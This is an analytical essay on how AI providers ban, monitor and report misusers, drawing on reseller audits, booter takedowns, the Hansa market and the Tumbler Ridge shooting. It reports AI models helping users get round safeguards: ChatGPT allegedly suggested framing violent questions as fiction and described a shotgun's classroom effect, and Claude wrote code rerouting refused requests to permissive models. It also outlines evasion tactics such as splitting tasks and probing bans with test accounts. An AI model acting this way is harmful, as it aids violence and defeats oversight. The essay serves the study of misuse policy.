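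Discounted access through a reseller can be worse and riskier than buying from the provider. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, in which a service that claimed to offer Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, against about 84 percent for Google's own. The service may have been passing requests to a weaker model. Resellers can also keep copies of everything their customers send, and some Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail. Someone planning a crime has particular reason to worry about a stranger holding those records, so a provider that pushes criminals towards resellers still leaves them somewhat worse off.

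Most resellers' customers are probably not planning crimes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand to regional restrictions and to prices that individual researchers and students struggle to afford. When a provider bans a reseller's account, it punishes everyone using it. Anthropic described an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. It turned out to be a reseller's channel for more than a dozen unrelated customers. If replacing it cost $5, each customer's share was under 50 cents, however serious or trivial their own breach.

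When someone uses a stolen API key, the victim pays for the usage. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against such theft, but his team also examined stolen data directly. One collection, taken from 5,871 infected computers, contained thousands of unexpired login sessions for technology and AI services and dozens of working API keys.

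Closing the account rightly cuts off the thief, but the thief loses only a key that was easy to get. The criminals mentioned earlier, who used a victim's key for about three weeks, had no account of their own for Anthropic to close. The owner may lose a service that their business depends on. In such cases, the right response to a flag is usually to contact the owner and replace the key. A warning sent only to whoever is using the key would be useless.

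### Closing linked accounts together

In the worked example, banning by network is as effective as punishing every minor breach, without punishing anyone for a mild request. Anthropic has moved in this direction. It says it tries to attribute the activity of resale networks to a particular organisation and then act against all of it, instead of banning accounts one by one.

Attribution takes more evidence than a single classifier flag, but it can be quite precise. In February, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. Some of the evidence came from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. But accounts may stay open while investigators work out who is behind them.

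The Alibaba case shows the limit of network enforcement. Banning nearly 5,000 accounts at once is about as large as such an action gets, but the operators had a separate second pool that survived. Some of their accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts do not always have the same owner. One resale network that Anthropic found in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Closing the whole network would probably be justified because resale breaks the rules, but customers who believed the service was legitimate would also lose access.

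Providers could extend a network ban across companies by sharing their findings. Anthropic has passed technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing seems most useful against groups like UNC5673, whose pools include accounts from several companies, because the group could lose accounts at all of them after one provider detects it. No provider appears to have published figures on how many accounts others closed as a result, so the size of the effect is unknown.

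### Identity checks

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution was an identifier that each person could get only once. A trusted intermediary would confirm that a person had not already received one, then certify a pseudonym without learning what it was. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on a letter the signer never reads. A provider could ban someone who held such an identifier without knowing their name, and that person could not get another.

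The checks AI providers use involve showing identity documents. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, and Persona, a specialist company, holds the ID and selfie on its behalf. OpenAI may ask businesses for official documents and a tax or registration number. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025, one government ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). This limit makes accounts scarcer, but a person with one passport could still verify about four organisations a year.

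Much depends on when the provider asks for identification. In April 2026, TechRadar quoted Anthropic as saying it was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". By September, Anthropic could require a check when its systems detected signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail. This is much fairer than banning on suspicion, because an innocent user can show a passport and keep using the account.

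For the adversary, however, a check on a suspicious account is almost the same as a ban. If a new account costs $5 and passing the check costs $200, they will abandon the old account and buy a new one. They face the $200 cost only if the provider requires the check before granting access, or if its systems soon flag the new account too. OpenAI's 2025 scheme came closer to this by requiring organisations to verify themselves before using some advanced models.

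It is also uncertain whether a check would add anything close to $200. Qian notes that in an earlier black market, built around the Worldcoin identity project, people's iris scans sold for under $30. Discounted access to Claude was still on sale in China after Anthropic's checks began, although the checks covered only some users and had not been running for long. Kirk's evidence on passkeys, which replace passwords with a credential stored on the user's device, is more encouraging. His team had not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked, but fraudsters may not have needed them yet, since most services still accept something weaker.

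Buying identities from poor people also harms the sellers. Qian warns that someone who sells a face scan may later find it attached to a fraudulent bank account. Checks that make a banned account more expensive to replace also make collecting such scans more profitable, and a provider should take that harm into account.

### Redwood Research's proposal

The most developed plan for combining these measures is *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. Redwood assumed that determined users would keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and asked whether a provider could still prevent disasters.

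For biological weapons, Redwood suggests removing the riskiest biology from the main model's training data and offering that knowledge only through a separate service. Customers would have to prove who they are, for example with a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would check their requests, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found signs of bioterrorism, the provider would permanently ban the user and tell the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, and consider suing them. This is strict early enforcement, because a failed jailbreak does no harm by itself.

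The plan works because a would-be bioterrorist probably needs a lot of help. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 requests and that the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5 percent. The chance of catching the user before the last request is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 percent

This calculation assumes that being caught ends the attempt, which is why the identity check matters. Without it, the user could open a new account after each ban and continue from the same point. Over 100 requests they would lose about five accounts, pay $25 at the earlier price, and finish with all the answers. At $200 per account they would pay $1,000, which would not stop a serious terrorist either. Redwood's plan relies on the provider having a real name to give to the police, which money does not easily replace.

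The calculation also treats the 100 requests as independent. If one adversary in five found a disguise that always fooled the monitors, the overall chance of catching an adversary would fall to about 80 percent. Redwood accepts that the plan fails against someone who can fool every monitor consistently, and hopes that users won't get enough attempts to learn how before a ban. How many attempts they get also depends on the price of a new account, although adversaries can practise on other models too.

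Even with a 0.6 percent failure rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 70 percent. To address this, Redwood proposes tracking how many cases reach the FBI. If more than three investigations are open at once, the provider would have to shut the service down or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

Experience since then supports the biology part of the plan, at least in outline. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires verified users, stored data and special programmes for trusted researchers. It reached this conclusion after cases that included a platform for virologists whose operator regained access within days of a ban. No published case yet shows how well such a system works against a determined bioterrorist.

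Redwood is less confident about cybercrime, which includes phishing. Hackers need many more requests to cause a disaster, so monitoring can be weaker. Redwood suggests that keeping the total below about 100,000 might be enough to limit the damage to $100 million. But cyber skills can't be moved to a separate service as easily as virology, and a provider may not be able to demand a passport from everyone who wants help with code. Redwood concedes that bans might not be effective without identity checks. Its fallback is to estimate the total damage and introduce the checks if the estimate passes a threshold.

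## Where banned users go

A banned user can continue the misuse with a different model instead of opening a new account with the same provider. Signing up with a rival may take a few minutes and cost nothing, and an open-weight model requires no account. A ban can therefore move misuse elsewhere without making the public safer.

Criminologists have for decades studied displacement, in which offenders respond to a security measure by changing the place, time, method or type of their crimes. A burglar who meets a new lock can try another street, wait for a quieter hour, learn to pick the lock or take up fraud. Someone banned for requesting phishing templates can switch models, reword the requests or go back to writing the emails by hand.

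Enforcement can also have the opposite effect and reduce offending in places that nobody targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know where the enforcement ends. Someone Anthropic bans may assume, rightly or wrongly, that Google is watching just as closely.

### Does crime move to the next street?

David Weisburd, who had helped run the Minneapolis patrol experiment, and several colleagues looked for displacement in Jersey City, New Jersey. Their study, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006), covered two areas with street markets in drugs and prostitution. The police cracked down in those areas but not on the neighbouring blocks, and observers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each in the target areas and on the neighbouring blocks.

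If anything, crime fell in the neighbouring blocks too, rather than simply moving there. Interviews suggested that people stayed put because moving meant going to unfamiliar places, entering other people's territory and losing regular customers.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers found much the same in a far larger body of evidence. Their 2009 review gathered 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. These measures are closer to denial than to punishment. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the evaluations' 574 checks for side effects, and a diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. Where crime did move, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

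Later reviews of hot-spot policing by Anthony Braga and colleagues also found that, on average, benefits spread slightly to the surrounding area. But when Christopher Blattman and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, doubling police patrols for eight months had little effect on total crime, and property crime seems to have moved to nearby streets. A thief who wants money can find it on many streets, and a fraudster can probably get what they need from many AI models.

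The offline studies mostly looked for displacement close by, so they could miss an offender who travelled across town or took up a different crime. Their subjects were also people for whom moving is hard. AI users have some attachment to a particular model, because they have learned how it behaves, built software around it and perhaps found a way to disguise requests from its safeguards. But tools that pool accounts from several companies may let them switch models by changing a setting. Rival providers also don't defend territory against newcomers, since they all want more customers.

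### When police shut down attack-for-hire sites

Websites known as booters are a better comparison. They sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters typically charge $10 to $20 a month, about as much as an AI subscription. Many of their customers are young and unskilled, and use them to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. When one site closes, customers can easily switch to another.

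In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured how attacks changed after police and others intervened. They used the running attack totals that booters publish to impress customers, and records from decoy machines that attackers try to exploit, which show who is under attack. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when the real number fell well below the estimate. They found five that matched known events.

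| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

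Because the researchers found the dips first and then looked for explanations, some matches could be coincidence. The differences between countries make that less likely. The fall after the Webstresser takedown was clear in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, where a European police operation might worry people less. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge, since Dutch police had led the operation.

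Arrests and court cases had less effect than the table suggests. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect across the prosecutions they examined, and other events in late 2018 may have contributed to the large fall after the Mirai sentencing. The longest effects followed actions that made many booters hard to find at once. Taking down just Webstresser, the largest booter, disrupted the market for only a few weeks.

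Customers did move to other booters, but small booters could not cope with the rush and sometimes stopped working, which limited displacement in a way the police hadn't planned. After the December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest services, the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market, which took months to recover.

Small obstacles also seem to put off many casual customers. When PayPal cut off the vDOS booter, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't show how many gave up, because some of the other 89 percent may have gone to a competitor. vDOS also probably remained profitable.

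The cheapest intervention was a set of Google search adverts. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing through 2017, though more slowly than attacks on American ones. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

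Collier and colleagues doubt that this was deterrence in the usual sense. Newcomers widely believed that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts corrected that belief. If they are right, the adverts had an advantage over a takedown, because people who no longer want to launch an attack do not look for another supplier. A provider's warning to a first-time offender could work the same way if the user did not already know the rule.

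### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police tried again on a larger scale. They seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, which took about half of all working booters offline, and seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters. People who registered on them received a warning, and later customers could not be sure whether a new site was run by the police.

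*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data, because the police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers hosted, which logged more than 20 million events. The researchers combined these with web traffic estimates, forum posts, Telegram messages and four separate sets of attack records, and analysed the weekly totals with the same kind of model as the earlier study.

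The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. One set of decoy machines recorded a fall from around 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000. The security company Netscout recorded a fall from roughly 100,000 to 70,000 in the type of attack that booters most often sell. These figures may overstate the effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four datasets.

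Of the 48 booter sites in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, and nine had already survived the first. The first wave had removed the operators who were easiest to discourage, so those left for the second were mostly determined to stay. A provider that repeatedly bans the same population should likewise expect its bans to become less effective as a deterrent.

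The revived sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals had, yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers went to new booters or found other ways to attack. The two biggest services, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived both waves, but small newcomers accounted for most of the recovery. The total number of attacks is therefore a much better measure of the operation's success than traffic to the seized sites. Similarly, Anthropic could infer little about overall misuse from a fall in misuse on Claude.

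Some customers probably gave up. Of about 653,000 network addresses that reached the seized sites, three-quarters visited only one. The people behind those addresses may have lost interest or gone straight to a booter that the police had missed, and the data don't show which. Hardly any visitors used a VPN or similar service, which suggests that most were not experienced criminals.

The police may have had a more lasting effect on what people believed. Five years earlier, users of the same hacking forum had often described booters as legal or assumed that nobody would enforce the law. By 2023, more of them expected arrests, and some operators left the business. Although this change did not keep attacks down, it is the closest thing in the booter research to a diffusion of benefits, because it affected the whole market and not only the seized sites.

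The comparison with booters may understate or overstate how easily banned AI users can move to another provider. In 2018, small booters collapsed under the load of customers who fled the large ones, but Google could easily absorb everyone OpenAI bans. Booters also sell much the same thing, while AI models differ in what they can do, so a banned user who moves may have to settle for a worse model.

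### What blocked and banned AI users did next

The clearest example in AI involves Zhipu, a Chinese lab known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu eventually gave up. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to another American company's top model, specifically because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker.

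Zhipu took its training data mainly from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. So Anthropic protected its best model, but Zhipu still had a leading American model to copy. Zhipu could tolerate losing accounts, since it had rotated through 273 fraudulent ones in ten days in an earlier campaign. Poor answers did more to make it move, because new accounts would not fix them.

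Displacement can also happen between one company's models. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, including mutations that might help the virus spread among mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

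Anthropic estimated that these weaker models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, however, and the researcher might also have used other companies' models without its knowledge. Even so, this is the most favourable kind of displacement, because although the researcher did not stop, the available substitute was considerably less useful for the dangerous part of the work.

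Other users have automated the move. Anthropic reports that after the virologists' platform got round its ban, the developers changed the service to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. A scientist on the platform might therefore never notice a refusal. Before releasing the change, the developers tested it with forbidden prompts and counted any that reached Claude as a failure.

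OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who worked on covert propaganda. In mid-October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

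The person's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. It is also not known whether another model helped with the plan that ChatGPT had refused. The person had drafted six lines of attack before asking for help, and the eventual campaign used five of them, so the person may have needed little help. The posts that OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, but this seems to be because the campaign was weak, not because ChatGPT refused.

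Users have sometimes already moved to other models by the time they are banned. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further work on the design, but the finished system ran on local models and was unaffected. An earlier ban would have achieved more, though no part of the project was minor misuse.

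These cases all involve persistent people, many backed by an employer or a state, and providers learned of the moves only because the users left traces. A small-time fraudster who lost an account and gave up would not appear in a threat report. Nobody has measured how many banned users of AI models stop rather than move elsewhere or return. The booter studies only suggest that the share who stop is well above zero for casual users and small for committed ones.

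### How far behind open-weight models are

A banned user who moves to another leading provider loses very little capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gave similar scores in May 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (158), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (157) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156). The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. Someone banned by one of the three American companies would have lost at most two points by moving to another, provided the new company did not ban them too. Only a user banned by all the leading providers would have had to accept the larger drop to an open-weight model.

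That drop averaged about four months of progress between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider on hacking. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026), is that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a slightly smaller gap that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that models had to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and was nearly seven months behind on the networks. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

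Tests disagree on whether open-weight models are quickly closing the gap with closed models, and progress among closed models is uneven. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match them. In July, a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

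Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public test questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on the public questions, deliberately or not. An attack on a real network is more like a private test.

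Even a model that is half a year behind can do a lot of harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A banned user may also pay less for the older capability. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved reliably cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open-weight models and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by asking again.

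*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the gap in months differs from the time a person needs to switch. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, made one well-documented switch as a defender. While investigating a security incident in July 2026, it found that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' files, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A company like that can switch easily, but a curious student may not know how to run a large model or want to pay for the hardware. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that smaller models that can run on a home graphics card took a year or less to match the best available models.

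The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can keep the move difficult for casual users by removing dangerous models. Removal makes copies harder to find, although people who already have one can keep using and sharing it. This resembles the closure of the hacking forum's booter section, which removed the place where customers found suppliers and had the longest-lasting effect of any event in the table. Removing models would do little against a state hacking group.

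### How much uplift a ban removes

Uplift is how much more harm, or how much faster, a user can do with a model than without it. If we know how many banned users stop and how good a substitute the others find, we can estimate how much uplift the bans remove. Let *s* be the share of banned users who stop, and *r* the uplift from the substitute as a share of the uplift from the original model. Then

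remaining uplift = (1 − s) × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of banned users stop and 80 percent move to a model that gives them 70 percent as much uplift. Total uplift falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of its original level, a drop of 44 percent. Of that drop, 20 percentage points come from the users who stopped and 24 from the others moving to a weaker model.

As the substitute improves, the second part shrinks and eventually disappears:

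| Uplift from the substitute | Nobody stops | 20% stop | 50% stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The last three columns show the fall in total uplift. When the substitute is just as good, a ban removes only the uplift of users who stop. This is roughly true for users who can move freely between the leading providers, and would be true for everyone if open-weight models caught up completely.

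Some banned users will return to the same model through a new account and lose no uplift. If 20 percent stop, 40 percent return and 40 percent move to the substitute that provides 70 percent of the uplift, the remaining uplift is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.68. Uplift then falls by 32 percent, instead of the 44 percent if the returning users had also moved to the substitute.

The value of *r* depends heavily on what the user wants to do. Almost any recent model can write a convincing phishing template, so *r* is close to 100 percent for that task, however far open-weight models are behind. It may be much lower for finding a new way into a well-defended network, and for some tasks the substitute may not work until a better one comes out. In that case, a ban would delay the user by roughly the gap in release dates, perhaps half a year for hacking. Users engaged in minor misuse therefore lose the least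 by switching. An early ban reduces uplift mainly if the user would later have needed a better model and the ban still keeps them from using one then.

The calculation also assumes that all banned users are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 are casual users who each gain one unit of uplift and ten are serious adversaries who each gain 50, for a total of 590 units. If the 20 who stop are all casual users, the other 80 account for 570 units. With a substitute that gives 70 percent of the uplift, those 80 keep 399 units, so the total falls by 32 percent. About four-fifths of that fall comes from the adversaries having a worse model. If the substitute is just as good, the bans remove only 20 units, or about 3 percent.

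## Watching, banning and reporting to police

The calculations above treat a ban as a loss to the user, but a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic also loses the ability to read what that person asks next. If the person moves to a rival's model, the provider may never learn what the phishing template was for. It could instead leave a minor violator's account open for a while and monitor it.

### What a provider learns by waiting

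A single minor breach rarely shows what a user intends. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that a person in China had used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The Moscow procurement manager's price enquiries also looked harmless until the manager used Claude to write briefings telling a director that the purchases were a way round European trade controls.

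Identifying a user's associates also takes time. If Anthropic had banned the Iranian spyware developer over a single refused request, it would have closed one of 16 organisations and had little evidence connecting it to the other 15.

Early bans also help the adversary work out what the provider detects. Suppose an intruder opens several accounts, words a request differently in each and sees which ones the provider closes. Three rounds of tests, each building on the last, take an afternoon if bans arrive within the hour, but six weeks if the provider waits two weeks before closing any account. Online game companies have long banned cheaters in delayed batches for this reason. Delay helps mainly with breaches that the provider flags without the user noticing. It gains little when the model has already refused the request, because the intruder immediately learns most of the answer from the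 refusal.

A provider that stores conversations can also learn a lot from old ones. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider can run such a search without leaving a suspect's account open, so continued watching is useful only for what the stored conversations don't already show.

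### The Hansa market

Police have faced the same choice. In June 2017, German police arrested two men suspected of running Hansa, a dark web market that sold mainly drugs. Dutch police then secretly took over the site and ran it for about four weeks. They altered it to record messages before encrypting them and tricked some sellers into uploading photographs that revealed their locations.

The police also made use of displacement. In early July an American-led operation closed AlphaBay, then the largest market of its kind, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the number of new members rose eightfold. The Dutch police closed Hansa on 20 July and passed about 10,000 addresses of foreign buyers to Europol, the EU's police agency. Officers later visited some Dutch buyers at home to warn them.

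Hansa's customers made some 27,000 purchases while the police ran the market. The Dutch police accepted that harm because they expected to identify far more people than if they had closed the market immediately. They also had judicial approval, a plan for ending the operation, and the ability to visit suspects at home. An AI provider has no police powers. Unless it passes what it learns to the police, the intended victims or other companies, it can use the information only to improve its own safeguards and close more accounts.

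### The cost of leaving an account open

Watching a user instead of banning them lets them keep getting the model's help. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. When a test launch of a guided rocket apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic doesn't suggest that it left the group's accounts open on purpose. Still, that session would have been the most revealing one for anyone watching, because it confirmed that the rocket existed, and it was also the worst time to help the group.

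Investigators also can't watch everyone. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 56,000 a week. Watching each account for just one hour before closing it would take about 1,400 full-time investigators. Watching one account in a hundred would take 14, which is affordable, but the provider would have to decide which accounts to watch, and a mild message from an account with a clean history gives it very little basis for choosing.

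Watching a user also creates a record of what the company knew. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones (2026) that companies sometimes document a worry about violence and then persuade themselves not to report it, which will look terrible if the person goes on to kill.

A provider can reduce the harm by continuing to block dangerous answers while it watches, so the user keeps the account but gets less from it. This is only as effective as the blocking, which users have often evaded by splitting their work into innocent-looking pieces.

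### The chikungunya grant application

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application, which led the company to investigate. The application was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research concerned how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Chikungunya is carried by mosquitoes, can cause weeks of severe pain and has no licensed treatment.

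Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, Anthropic investigated further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The investigation led to an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure to disguise its origin and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. But its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside that service. In that work, they described the scientists as customers sensitive to the classifier's refusals. Anthropic presumably learned much of what it knows about the platform from this careless use.

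That same month, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

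Anthropic then saw the rerouting of refused requests described earlier and learned that the chikungunya research was advancing. Claude was helping to edit drafts of the results, which described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. Anthropic inferred from these drafts that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

This seems to support watching, although Anthropic got the information as a by-product of trying and failing to remove the operator. The drawback was that Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Leaving the original accounts open might have taught Anthropic about as much, with the same drawback.

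Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and similar research could lead to better vaccines, so this case offers limited evidence about adversaries. It does support investigating some blocked requests instead of only counting them, since following up on an isolated refusal uncovered a whole platform. Nothing in the case suggests that the bans deterred anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

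On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home, then five children and an educator at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. According to Mother Jones, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and a group of employees had debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it.

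OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban for violent activity. It missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. OpenAI then reported that account to the police.

O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to police under its revised rules if it found the account today. Reviewers no longer need to see the target, means and timing of an attack in the conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks on the thresholds that its automated systems use. It also promised to direct users in distress to local helplines.

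The ban failed as incapacitation because the user could open another account. It is still unclear how much she used the second one. In September, a later Mother Jones article reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had suggested presenting violent questions as fiction to get round its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a further allegation that ChatGPT had advised her on weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If any of this came after June 2025, the ban ended OpenAI's view of the original account but did not stop ChatGPT from helping her.

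Another threat assessment practitioner told Mother Jones that people planning violence often get around a ban and carry on. In a recent case, someone who had got around a ban used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to the targets from at least ten email accounts. A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

Perhaps OpenAI should have called the police, but a referral might not have prevented the attack. Police had gone to the attacker's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had taken guns from the house and later returned them. She also had a history of involuntary hospitalisation. A call from OpenAI would have added to what police knew, but nobody can say what they would have done with it.

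The case is also famous because of how it ended. Nobody has published how many accounts that looked similar in June 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so we can't tell how unusual hers was. A policy has to cover those people too. Describing gun violence at length is very different from asking for a phishing template, so the case is very weak evidence on whether to ban people for minor breaches.

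### When to tell the police

A provider's choice of threshold affects which errors it makes. Suppose its staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | People referred who would have hurt no one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 993 |
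| 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one catches three more attackers but adds 797 mistaken referrals. That could be worthwhile if the police send someone trained to talk to troubled teenagers, but not if they send armed officers or ignore the report. Shankar's *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* reports that OpenAI defended its original decision partly by warning of "over-enforcement", which could distress young people and invade their privacy. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have sometimes mishandled the reports they received.

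Requiring an attack to be imminent can also leave too little time to act. The man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before the first shots, according to logs obtained by a local television station. No human reviewer could have responded in time. His earlier conversations had included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had used ChatGPT to prepare for nearly four months, which was ample time for a referral.

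OpenAI applies a somewhat different standard when the authorities approach it. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) will disclose user data without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. According to its report on such requests, it received ten emergency requests between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. These figures don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

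### Canada's response

Solomon said in March 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in the review of high-risk cases. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reports that Solomon also asked for the changes to apply retroactively, which would presumably mean reviewing old bans.

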